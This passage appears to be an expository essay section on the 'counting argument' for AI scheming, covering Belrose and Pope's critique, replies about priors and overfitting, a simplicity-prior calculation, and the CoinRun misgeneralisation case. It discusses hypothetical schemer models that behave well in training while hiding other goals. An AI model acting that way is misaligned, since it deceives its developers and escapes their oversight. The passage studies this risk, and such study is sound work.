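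Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attack the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed. In the table of three-bit rules, for example, only one of the eight rules that fit can be right about every unseen input. Yet trained networks usually do well on new inputs of the same kind.

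They also object that the argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. The result then depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and there is no neutral way to list all possible goals. Finally, they doubt the argument's assumption that a network has a goal separate from its behaviour.

Some of the replies agree that the strict version of the argument is weak because it assumes a uniform prior over goals, which describes training poorly. Critics found the same fault in the no-free-lunch theorem. Some of these replies also consider a looser version to be weak evidence. This version doesn't count goals. Its claim is only that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so nobody should dismiss the possibility.

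Other critics reject the comparison with overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but does badly on new cases. They argue that today's networks avoid overfitting because engineers spent years finding architectures and training methods that prevent it, and that nobody has comparable methods for preventing scheming. The experiments with random starting weights give this some support, because the preference for simple functions that helped networks generalise weakened when researchers widened the spread of those weights.

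Both sides depend on assumptions about the network's prior. The strict counting argument assumes each goal is about equally likely. Belrose and Pope's comparison assumes that whatever makes networks generalise well on ordinary tasks also favours the goals developers intend. The looser argument requires only that the prior give schemers substantial total weight, even if each one is unlikely.

The number of possible schemers does not by itself determine how likely scheming is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one intended goal and a million possible schemers, and that each schemer takes 25 more bits to describe because it also has to work out how to behave in training. A simplicity prior then favours the intended goal by about 34 to 1. If the extra reasoning takes only 15 bits, the same prior favours scheming by about 31 to 1. Nobody has measured these description lengths for a real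 network, and they would depend on the description language.

The overfitting comparison is also limited because it relies on networks usually generalising well to new cases from the same source as their training data. A schemer differs from an honest system mainly in situations where it could act on its own goal without being stopped, and the training data may contain none of these. The CoinRun agent generalised well to new levels with the coin at the end, even though it had learned the wrong goal.

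CoinRun also doesn't support the strict counting argument. The agent learned a simple goal closely related to the coin, rather than a random draw from all the goals that earned full reward in training. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to make that goal much less common.
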